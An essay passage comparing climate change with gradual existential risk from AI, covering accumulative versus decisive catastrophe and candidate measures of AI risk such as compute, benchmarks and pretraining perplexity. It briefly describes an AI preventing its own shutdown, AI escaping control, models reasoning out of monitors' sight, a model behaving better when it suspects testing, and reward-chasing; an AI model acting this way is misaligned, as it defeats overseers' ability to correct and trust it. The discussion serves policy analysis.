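# Climate change as a model for gradual existential risk from AI

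## The comparison between AI risk and climate change

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a loss of humanity's prospects from which it cannot recover. Researchers study supervolcanoes, nuclear war and, increasingly, artificial intelligence as possible causes. In most of their AI scenarios, one sudden event causes the catastrophe. Some researchers think AI could also cause one gradually, through many harms that each look manageable. One comparison they use is climate change, where no single car or power station does much damage.

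The second half of the definition, which concerns lost potential, is vaguer than the first. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) calls the usual wording "deeply ambiguous", because deciding what counts as lost potential requires first deciding what humanity should value in the long run. The problem is worse for slow scenarios than for sudden ones, since slow scenarios tend to leave people alive in a broken civilisation.

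### Two routes to catastrophe

The best-known story of sudden catastrophe is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone gives a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) the goal of making paperclips. The system gathers resources and prevents anyone from switching it off, because both steps help with almost any goal, and humanity does not survive. In her *Philosophical Studies* paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) treats this story as typical of what she calls the decisive hypothesis, the view that the risk from superintelligent AI is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills humanity or permanently cripples it. For this view she mainly cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote in 2020 that he took a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" and excluded "any combination of events that is bad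 in sum".

Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, concerns such combinations. "Smaller, lower-severity disruptions" build up over time and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until some event triggers an irrecoverable collapse. The trigger need not be large, since the earlier damage leaves society unable to survive a shock it could otherwise have withstood. Her examples include manipulation, mass surveillance and job loss, which other writers usually treat as AI ethics problems separate from existential risk. She shows how they interact in a scenario set in 2040.

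The two hypotheses also differ in how disruption spreads. On the decisive pathway, a single AI system affects nearly everything at once. The accumulative pathway involves many AI systems, each disrupting some part of the economy or politics. These disruptions reinforce one another, and each round further reduces the capacity for self-correction.

An obvious objection to the hypothesis is that humanity has survived the collapse of earlier civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but this answers only half of the objection, because the hypothesis also requires the damage to be permanent. The pandemic is poor evidence of that, since economies and supply chains largely recovered.

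Other writers have adopted the distinction anyway. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, divides systemic AI risks into decisive and accumulative ones and puts mass unemployment and the erosion of shared knowledge in the second group. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists accumulative catastrophe alongside takeover by a misaligned system, as a separate danger that solving alignment alone would not remove. The meaning has shifted a little. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the term to harms that grow out of people's repeated daily use of AI, and treats them as a different kind of risk from existential threats. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, groups Kasirzadeh with writers on "gradual disempowerment", who expect people to hand over more and more decisions to AI until they no longer control their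 own institutions. Gradual disempowerment is closely related to accumulative risk, but it can happen without a final shock or a collapse.

### What the greenhouse-gas comparison contains

Kasirzadeh likens the gradual build-up of AI harms to climate change and to the spread of nuclear weapons, giving each one sentence. On climate, she writes that each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor, but together the emissions produce large and potentially irreversible changes. From both cases she concludes that existential risk can grow out of small incidents or decisions that erode safety margins. In passing, she counts climate change among existential threats, which not everyone accepts. Ord had already contrasted the sudden danger of nuclear war with the slow accumulation of everyone's small choices in climate change, and Kasirzadeh extends that contrast to AI.

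The comparison is an illustration with no worked-out model behind it. The time axis in her diagram of the two pathways has no units. She leaves the question of how to set critical thresholds to other work, and she says that models of the feedbacks between AI harms still have to be built and checked against data.

The two cases also differ in what accumulates. Greenhouse gases build up in the air and cause harms such as heatwaves and floods, whereas in Kasirzadeh's hypothesis the harms themselves build up. A strict counterpart to greenhouse gases would be some quantity in AI whose growth makes manipulation, job loss and the other harms more likely or more severe, but she does not name one.

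### The four determinants of risk

Climate researchers divide risk into standard components. This makes it easier to see which parts of a climate case have an AI counterpart. In the 2010s the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, used three determinants of risk: hazard, exposure and vulnerability. *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment* (Simpson, Mach and colleagues, 2021) proposed a fourth, response, which covers both what people do about the danger and what they fail to do. The IPCC's latest full assessment keeps three determinants but describes them as "shaped by responses".

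The climate column below follows Simpson and colleagues' example of railways in the 2018 European heatwave. The AI column applies the same terms to the loss of paid work.

| Determinant | Railways in the 2018 heatwave | Paid work lost to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: the damaging event | Extreme heat | AI systems take over much of what people are paid to do |
| Exposure: who or what is in its way | Track that lay in the heat for a long time | Workers in the affected jobs, and towns that depend on their wages |
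| Vulnerability: how easily they are hurt | Rails with a low tolerance for heat, some of which buckled | Households with few savings and no other income |
| Response: what people do about it | Restrictions on shipping, the alternative to rail, because drought had lowered the rivers | Retraining and income support, or a rush by firms to automate before their rivals do |

The response row differs from the others because a response can make things worse. Carbon Brief's *How to assess the multiple interacting risks of climate change* (2021), a plain-language account by the researchers behind the framework, gives the example of the Cape Town drought that peaked in 2018. Households that could afford it arranged their own water supplies, and the city then lost much of its income from selling water. Simpson and colleagues add that the city was considering expensive projects such as desalination at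 the time.

AI researchers do not all use climate-risk terms such as "hazard" in the same way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar chain, from capable AI to its widespread use to people who can no longer afford to live, but it calls the capable systems the "hazard" and the displacement of workers the "event." It concludes that intervening at the source is hard because people want capable AI, so most of the work is in shaping how society adopts the technology and making sure people's needs are still met. In climate terms, that means working on exposure and vulnerability while the hazard grows.

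### How to test an analogy

In an argument from analogy, we observe that one thing, the source, resembles another, the target, in some known ways, and infer that the target probably shares some further feature of the source. Here climate change is the source and AI is the target.

Counting resemblances is not a sound way to judge such an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a counterexample from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent lines do, because the shared logical rules have nothing to do with gathering.

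The philosopher Mary Hesse offered a better criterion in the 1960s. She distinguished the similarities between source and target from the relations within each, and set three requirements. Some of the similarities must be observable. Within the source, a causal link must connect the shared features to the feature one wants to infer. And the target must not be known to lack the source's essential properties or causal relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the first requirement, because many important analogies in mathematics and physics start from shared mathematical structure. It considers the causal requirement a bit strict, since a strong correlation is sometimes enough. But claims about how a catastrophe comes about should surely require a causal link. John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, goes further and denies that any general formula separates good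 analogies from bad ones. Each inference needs a fact to support it, and someone has to check whether that fact holds.

Norton's example of heat shows how an analogy can mislead. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid would, and scientists of the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries had good reason to pursue the comparison. It led them to conclude that heat is a substance whose total amount never changes. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that this was false, because heat and mechanical work convert into each other. The comparison still described the flow of heat well. An analogy can support one inference but not another, so asking whether AI is "like" climate change is not much use without saying what the comparison is for.

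The comparison can be tested by identifying the property that supports the inference in the climate case and asking whether AI shares it. Kasirzadeh's version, for example, depends on accumulation. Small emissions matter because gas from separate sources stays in the air long enough to add up. AI-driven disruptions could be just as small and numerous without accumulating, if institutions recovered from each one before the next arrived. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, but her hypothesis assumes that the overall trend is towards fragility. Testing that assumption requires evidence about AI, which climate science cannot provide.

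### How analogies mislead policy

Skipping that check has practical consequences, because people design institutions by analogy. Kohler (2024), in *Analysis of key AI analogies*, compares AI with aliens, the brain, climate change, electricity, the Industrial Revolution, the neocortex and nuclear fission. Kohler traces calls for an "IPCC for AI" to the climate analogy and calls for an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, to the fission analogy. The paper lists five similarities between AI and climate change and five differences. Both problems need global cooperation that individual countries are tempted to leave to others, and both involve very large companies. But climate scientists agree on the basics far more than AI researchers do, and they study a whole planet, whereas AI researchers mostly study single products. Kohler warns that no precedent matches AI across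 the fifty or more features that matter for governing it, and that relying on a single precedent leads to overconfidence.

Sometimes the lesson also rests on a mistaken account of the historical case. According to a popular story, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to keep quiet about their fission research, and their silence crippled Germany's wartime programme by leading it to choose heavy water over graphite. This story is obviously useful to advocates of secrecy in AI. But Kohler points to a later history, based on German documents, in which a German scientist had worked out the problem with the graphite and told the army how to make it pure enough. The army chose heavy water mainly because of cost.

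The nuclear comparison has the largest critical literature. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an agency modelled on the IAEA, and most of the analyses stress that the model fits badly. Nuclear inspectors deal with physical material, while AI is software that spreads and changes quickly. Anyone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can copy them, which is impossible with uranium. Researchers also tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, but the phrase persists in public debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns about this kind of entrenchment, in which a misleading analogy persists because people arrange the evidence to suit it.

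Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison, arguing that much of its value does not depend on close similarity. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes ambitious proposals possible to discuss, and provides warnings. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1940s American proposal for international control of atomic energy, partly because it looked like a way to lock in American dominance. AI agreements that freeze one country's lead may well meet the same response. Even learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. These points seem right, and they apply to the comparison with climate change too, but only when someone has checked where the analogy fails.

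### Three doubts and nine cases

Three differences seem most likely to undermine the comparison with climate change. AI changes over months and years, much faster than the climate, which changes over decades and centuries. AI systems can also pursue goals and react to what people do, unlike carbon dioxide. Finally, climate scientists can measure the concentration of greenhouse gases, which drives warming, but AI researchers have not agreed on a single quantity that plays the same role.

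The next nine cases examine the comparison roughly in the order in which a slow catastrophe would unfold. The first five concern the danger itself: its driver, harm that builds slowly, harm that comes from making other dangers worse, shocks that spread, and the worst outcomes. Two more concern institutions (the IPCC, and the ozone, Kyoto and Paris agreements), and one concerns adaptation. These eight include disputed science and disappointing treaties as well as successes, because using only tidy examples would make the comparison look stronger than it is. The ninth case, automated AI research, comes from AI rather than climate change. If AI's speed and agency weaken the comparison, they should weaken it most in this case.

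## Carbon dioxide and the search for a measure of AI risk

Climate policy can set a global target because one gas, carbon dioxide, causes most of the long-term warming, and scientists can calculate roughly how much warming a given amount of it causes. A government assessing how a new steelworks will affect the climate can start by estimating how many tonnes of carbon dioxide it will emit. The comparison with AI would be much more useful if AI risk had a similar quantity to measure.

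### From emissions to warming

The Global Carbon Budget, an annual account by an international team of scientists, estimated carbon dioxide emissions in 2025 at 42.2 billion tonnes. Fossil fuels and cement produced 38.1 billion tonnes, and changes in land use, mainly deforestation, produced the rest. Plants, soils and the oceans absorb a little over half of what people emit. The rest stays in the air, where every 7.8 billion tonnes raises the concentration by one part per million. If 45% stays, a year's emissions add 42.2 × 0.45 ÷ 7.8, or about 2.4 parts per million. Such additions have raised the concentration from about 278 parts per million before industrialisation to 425.7 in 2025.

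Carbon dioxide absorbs heat that the Earth would otherwise radiate to space. Scientists call the resulting change in the planet's energy balance radiative forcing, and they measure it in watts per square metre. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues published a simple approximation in 1998:

forcing = 5.35 × ln(C ÷ C₀)

Here C is the concentration now, C₀ is the concentration before industrialisation, and ln is the natural logarithm. For 2025 the formula gives 5.35 × ln(425.7 ÷ 278), or about 2.3 watts per square metre. Doubling the concentration gives 3.7, whatever the starting level. The relationship is logarithmic because the gas already absorbs nearly all the heat at the wavelengths where it absorbs best. Extra gas absorbs heat mostly at the edges of that band, so each tonne adds slightly less forcing than the one before.

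The planet then warms until it again radiates as much energy as it receives. The eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is called equilibrium climate sensitivity, and the IPCC's best estimate is 3°C. The forcing from carbon dioxide in 2025 was about 61% of the forcing from a doubling, so if the concentration stayed at its 2025 level for many centuries, carbon dioxide alone would warm the planet by about 1.8°C. The warming so far is smaller, mainly because the oceans heat up slowly and particles from burning fuel reflect some sunlight, although methane and other gases add to the warming.

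### Working out a carbon budget

Although this chain contains a logarithm, warming is nearly proportional to the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted, at about 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes. Each extra tonne in the air adds less forcing than the one before, but this is roughly offset because, as emissions accumulate, the land and oceans absorb a smaller share of them and the oceans take up heat more slowly.

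People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1850 and 2019. At 0.45°C per thousand billion tonnes, the rule gives 1.1°C of warming, which is also about what the IPCC estimates people had caused by the 2010s. The match is partly luck, because it depends on the warming from other gases and the cooling from particles offsetting each other.

Because the line is nearly straight, a temperature limit implies a limit on total emissions. The Global Carbon Budget's 2025 edition estimated that, for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, the world could emit 170 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2026. For 2°C, the figure was 1,055 billion. At the 2025 rate of 42.2 billion tonnes a year, these budgets would last about 4 and 25 years. If emissions stayed at that rate through 2026, roughly 128 and 1,013 billion tonnes would remain at the start of 2027. A straight-line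 decline to zero from then would make the budgets last twice as long as constant emissions would, so emissions would have to reach zero in about 2033 for 1.5°C and about 2075 for 2°C.

The extra half degree between the limits allows another 885 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Dividing half a degree by 0.45 degrees per trillion tonnes would give about 1,100 billion. Most of the difference comes from other gases, above all methane, whose warming uses up part of the half degree. Policymakers often convert these gases into a single measure, "carbon dioxide equivalent", but even this measure rests partly on a convention about the period to count. A tonne of methane traps about 28 times as much heat as a tonne of carbon dioxide over a century, and about 80 times as much over twenty years.

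### What remains uncertain in climate science

The biggest scientific uncertainty is climate sensitivity. A panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it between 1.5°C and 4.5°C in 1979. Four decades later, the IPCC's likely range had narrowed only to 2.5°C to 4°C, largely because clouds can dampen or amplify warming and are hard to model. At the 2025 concentration, the IPCC's range implies 1.5°C to 2.5°C of eventual warming from carbon dioxide.

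Much of this uncertainty carries over to the budget. The likely range for warming per thousand billion tonnes is 0.27°C to 0.63°C, so the same emissions could cause more than twice as much warming at the high end of the range as at the low end. The budget also depends on what chance of success is acceptable, which is a political choice. For 1.5°C, counting from 2020, the IPCC's latest assessment gave a budget of 300 billion tonnes for an 83% chance of success and 900 billion for a 17% chance.

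Despite this uncertainty, more carbon dioxide means more warming. A tonne warms the planet as much whether it comes from Brazil or Poland, and about as much whether it was emitted today or in 1990. Independent stations measure the gas in the air, so no emitter can lower the reading by changing its accounts. A measure of AI risk with these properties could be useful even if the size of the effect were very uncertain.

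### The argument for a single channel

In *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (Second Thoughts, 2023), the software engineer Steve Newman proposed AI capability as the counterpart to greenhouse gases. He argued that both problems have a wide range of effects "mediated through a single channel". Greenhouse gases drive heatwaves, drought and sea-level rise. Growing AI capability drives targeted misinformation and job loss, and raises the possibility that AI escapes human control. Both channels also have many sources. Transport, rice farming and cement emit greenhouse gases, while bigger budgets, better training methods, new model designs and specialised chips make AI more capable.

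Newman drew from this the political lesson that people worried about deepfakes and people worried about extinction could work on the same cause, just as people worried about heatwaves and people worried about rainfall can. He also thought any particular target would be arbitrary, whether for warming or for AI. Each tenth of a degree makes matters somewhat worse, and each step in AI capability does the same for most AI harms. He made an exception for the point at which AI could escape human control, but that point cannot serve as a target either, because nobody knows where it lies.

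He then conceded that global warming is objectively measurable, "unlike AI capabilities and (especially) risks", which is the most important difference here. It weakens the policy lesson more than the political one, because a broad coalition can form around a cause it cannot measure but needs a measurement to divide up a budget. Since 2023, researchers and companies have proposed several ways to quantify capability, and legislators have written some of those numbers into law.

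### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. It is much like emissions in that it comes from physical machines that use electricity, anyone with access to the records can count it, and the amounts from separate runs add up. Lawmakers have adopted it for these reasons. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define the models that trigger their main duties, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

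In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, some with far fewer. These included models that had advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models. Anthropic has suggested a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. It expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than of most rivals', because it thinks it trains more efficiently.

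In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computer clusters, since dangerous models might soon need only small ones. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more than 10²⁶. His correction is fair, and the threshold may still catch the most capable systems for now, but this does little to make compute a stable measure.

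A tonne of carbon dioxide has about the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, but a computing operation produces more capability in 2026 than it did in 2023, and more at an efficient company than at a wasteful one. Legislators can keep lowering the compute threshold, but they must first find out how capable models have become, which the threshold was supposed to indicate. The laws also count compute for each model rather than in total, like a climate law that restricted the size of each power station but not how many a company could build.

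### Benchmarks and the length of tasks

Measuring capability directly avoids the drift in efficiency. The usual tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, but benchmarks become less useful as scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this happening to MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, but GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% without cheating, and the test cannot measure improvement beyond that point.

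METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses the length of tasks instead. It records how long skilled people take to complete each task and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model that completes half of the tasks that take people two hours has a time horizon of two hours. The scale has no ceiling in principle, and hours are easier to understand than points on a test.

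The growth rate of this measure is more reliable than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as individual people's times differ. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

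Benchmark tasks also tend to be tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared task lengths projected from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Other people made these projections from METR's trend, so the gap is not evidence that METR mismeasured its own tasks. It does show how much benchmark results can differ from AI's performance on work where it could replace people.

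Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. To get round the limits of any single test, the research group Epoch AI combines many in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The best available score on the index rose by 6 points a year among models without step-by-step reasoning, and by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. But when Epoch AI checked four capability measures for acceleration, it found it in only three.

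A combined index can rank AI models well without measuring how far apart they are. A rise from 140 to 150 may not represent the same gain in ability as a rise from 170 to 180, and the effect of either on jobs or elections is unknown. The harm a degree of warming does to society also varies, but a degree is always the same increase in temperature.

### OpenAI's proposal to track perplexity

OpenAI's candidate comes from an earlier stage, pretraining, in which developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Later they use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, to turn it into a useful assistant. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model consistently gives a probability of one half to the piece of text that comes next, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally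 likely options. If the probability is one quarter, its perplexity is 4. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this simple process produces most of a model's intelligence and that other methods mainly harness it. He published the essay on 22 November, along with OpenAI's own record of its models' loss. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the company's latest models. New skills appeared along the way, from fluent conversation to results on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", though he has not said where the first limit should be. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who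 lead OpenAI, called more broadly for limits on how capable AI becomes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes their proposal as requiring safeguards before each step up in capability.

Perplexity has advantages over a benchmark. It can still measure improvement after models answer every question on a benchmark correctly, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It can also show changes that are less clear in other measures. At METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had fallen by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

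The same record may be a misleading measure of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they are almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from work done after pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact, because OpenAI tested its models on its own computer code and recent models train more heavily on code.

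Models with public weights provide some evidence on both points. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov examined 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Perplexities on code and on ordinary web text gave similar results, which weakens Ord's objection. Perplexity and release date together also predicted a model's score on the Epoch index well. But at a fixed perplexity the score still rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models, as if a tonne of carbon dioxide warmed the planet more each year. If the same holds at the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

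### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with his own company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange by 机器之心, gives the data behind these drawbacks. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

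| Model | Company | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

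The companies' losses are on different scales, so they can be compared only within a company. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026) discusses the same pair in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 is a bigger problem for Pachocki's proposal. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Uncertainty about climate sensitivity doesn't lead to this kind of error, because under every credible estimate more carbon dioxide makes the planet warmer.

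Kaplan also thinks developers could deliberately worsen their loss with almost no downside. They could change how training winds down, or train the model for something other than predicting the next piece of text, and recover the lost ability later. Customers do not pay for a good pretraining loss, so a bad one would not reduce sales. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to text that does occur, but it could be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, though perhaps not a subtler one. Measuring the composition of the air does not have this problem, which arises when people control the driver of a risk and want to hide it.

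Kaplan's remaining worry is that a cap on pretraining would push companies into heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. He cites an automated audit of four Claude models, in which lower scores mean less misbehaviour. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, and scores fell as the models got larger, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is thin support, because the audit covers only four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be under test, so it may have behaved better for that reason. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. He also accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning where monitors cannot read it, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for wanting a limit on pretraining.

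Perplexity is still useful despite these problems. Kaplan prefers it to compute as a sign of capability, and expects that a company could one day stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single run. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a shared test set, which would solve the problem of mismatched scales. They support a limit despite its faults because it would slow progress somewhat and others could amend it. They mainly want to add curbs on improvements in training methods, because these improvements would otherwise accumulate unused and allow a sudden jump if the limit lapsed. The case on climate treaties covers whether companies could agree on any such limit.

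### Does gradual harm follow capability?

Capability might be the wrong driver to measure for the accumulative pathway, even if it could be measured perfectly. Carbon dioxide traps heat once it is in the air, but a capable model affects society only when someone uses it. Anthropic's unreleased model has the highest score in the table above, yet it has not displaced any workers outside the company or misled any voters. A much weaker model that hundreds of millions of people consult every day could do both.

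Of the four determinants of risk, the hazard is the one to which carbon dioxide is more directly tied than AI capability is. Damage from climate change also depends on exposure and vulnerability, so capability should not be rejected as a measure merely because harm depends on other things too. But a climate hazard such as extreme heat follows from the concentration of carbon dioxide. In the case of lost work, the hazard is that AI systems take over much of what people do for pay, which requires firms to buy the systems and reorganise around them. Many human decisions therefore come between capability and the hazard.

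Newman's argument still has some merit. Firms adopt AI because it is useful, so deployment tends to follow capability after a delay. Some harms, such as convincing fake video, also cannot begin until models reach a certain standard. After that point, however, the harm depends more on how much fake video people make and how well newspapers and courts can detect it. Most of the damage could still grow even if models stopped improving at that stage.

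Dependence on AI looks like a better candidate for the quantity that accumulates. When a hospital or a tax office hands work to AI, its staff gradually lose the skill to do the work themselves, and the organisation stops recruiting people who have it. Rebuilding that skill can take years, even if the organisation stops using AI immediately. Dependence therefore persists, and persistence is why small emissions of carbon dioxide add up. Dependence also affects recovery, because an institution that cannot work without AI is less able to survive an AI failure. But this mechanism is a conjecture, and nobody has shown that dependence across hospitals, banks and ministries adds up to anything as regular as 0.45°C of warming per thousand billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Strong institutions could also keep people in practice, which would make the same level of AI use much safer.

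Pachocki and Kaplan were mostly addressing a different problem, which is how to keep AI development from outrunning the ability to understand and supervise it. Kaplan's stated aim is to avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. That danger depends heavily on capability and belongs mainly to the decisive pathway. A limit on perplexity might be a reasonable precaution against a takeover but do little to stop a society from slowly losing the knowledge it needs to run itself.

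### A set of indicators

The alternative is to track several things at once. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores measured after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of this research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Lorica likewise thinks AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

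Several indicators are harder to manipulate than one. A company that deliberately worsens its pretraining loss would still have to explain a high capability score. Outside checks matter as much as the choice of indicator, since most of the figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, which would make the figures a little closer in independence to measurements from an atmospheric monitoring station.

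Climate scientists use sets of indicators too. The World Meteorological Organization tracks ocean heat, sea level, glaciers and sea ice alongside temperature and carbon dioxide. Known physics connects these indicators, so scientists can interpret them together and explain a year in which the surface cools while the oceans gain heat. If AI's share of research doubled while oversight improved by a tenth, researchers would have no theory for working out whether the risk had risen. They could combine the figures into an index, but they would have to choose the weights by judgement, with much less scientific basis than there is for converting methane into its carbon dioxide equivalent.

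The proposed indicators also mostly cover what happens inside AI laboratories. To track gradual harm, governments would need figures on use and recovery, such as the share of benefit claims that AI decides without review, or how long a hospital could run safely with its AI systems switched off. Regulators could collect the second figure through drills like those banks already hold for computer failures. These measures would show whether a particular institution was becoming harder to repair, which a training run's compute and perplexity cannot show. They would not yield a global budget, however, and a country could do well on one measure and badly on another.

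## Sea-level rise and harm that builds slowly

Researchers can ask whether AI's harms could build up slowly and become hard to undo, even without an agreed measure of AI risk. Sea-level rise is one of the best-understood climate harms that do both. According to the IPCC, average sea level rose by about 20 centimetres between 1901 and 2018. The rate was 1.3 millimetres a year until 1971 and 3.7 millimetres a year between 2006 and 2018. People can't see a rise of a few millimetres a year, but they do see storm floods, which a higher sea makes deeper.

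Governments in the United Nations climate convention call this kind of damage slow-onset. In the Cancún Agreements of 2010 they listed eight slow-onset events: sea-level rise, increasing temperatures, ocean acidification, glacial retreat and its related impacts, salinization, land and forest degradation, loss of biodiversity, and desertification. Rising temperatures cause much of the rest of the list. These processes have no date, so a farmer whose well turns salty over fifteen years cannot tell an insurer when the loss happened, as a family that loses its house in a hurricane can.

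### Stocks, flows and delay

Slow-onset harm is easiest to understand as a stock, a quantity that exists at a given moment, like the water in a bath. Flows add to the stock or drain it over time. If someone turns the tap halfway down, the bath keeps filling as long as water enters faster than it drains, though people often expect a stock to fall as soon as its inflow does.

When damage heals slowly, the total can keep rising even after a policy has sharply cut new damage, so a government that judges the policy by the total can wrongly conclude that it has failed. Suppose a stock of damage stands at 100, heals by 2% a year and receives 10 units of new damage a year. After one year it reaches 108. If a policy halves the new damage to 5 units a year, the stock still rises to 103 in the first year. It passes 200 after about 54 years and keeps rising towards 250, the level at which healing equals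 new damage. To stop the rise at once, the policy would have to cut new damage by 80%. Even with no new damage, the stock would take 34 years to fall from 100 to 50.

Sea level has a further source of delay. The ocean's surface warms within decades, but the heat takes centuries to reach the deep water, which expands as it warms. Ice sheets also keep losing ice until their size suits the new climate. Scientists call change that past emissions have already made unavoidable "committed" change. The IPCC estimates that over the next 2,000 years sea level will rise by 2 to 3 metres if warming stops at 1.5°C, 2 to 6 metres if it stops at 2°C, and 19 to 22 metres if it stops at 5°C. The estimate for 1.5°C averages 1 to 1.5 millimetres a year, less than half the recent rate, so it means that the sea will keep rising for a very long time after warming stops, but not that it will rise ever faster.

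If people stopped emitting carbon dioxide altogether, the IPCC expects that the surface temperature would stay roughly level, because the ocean would go on absorbing both heat and carbon dioxide and the two effects would nearly cancel. Sea level would still keep rising. Matthias Mengel and colleagues estimated in 2018 that each five-year delay in the peak of carbon dioxide emissions adds about 20 centimetres to sea level in 2300, and few of the people who choose the delay will see any of that rise.

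### Tipping points and the West Antarctic ice sheet

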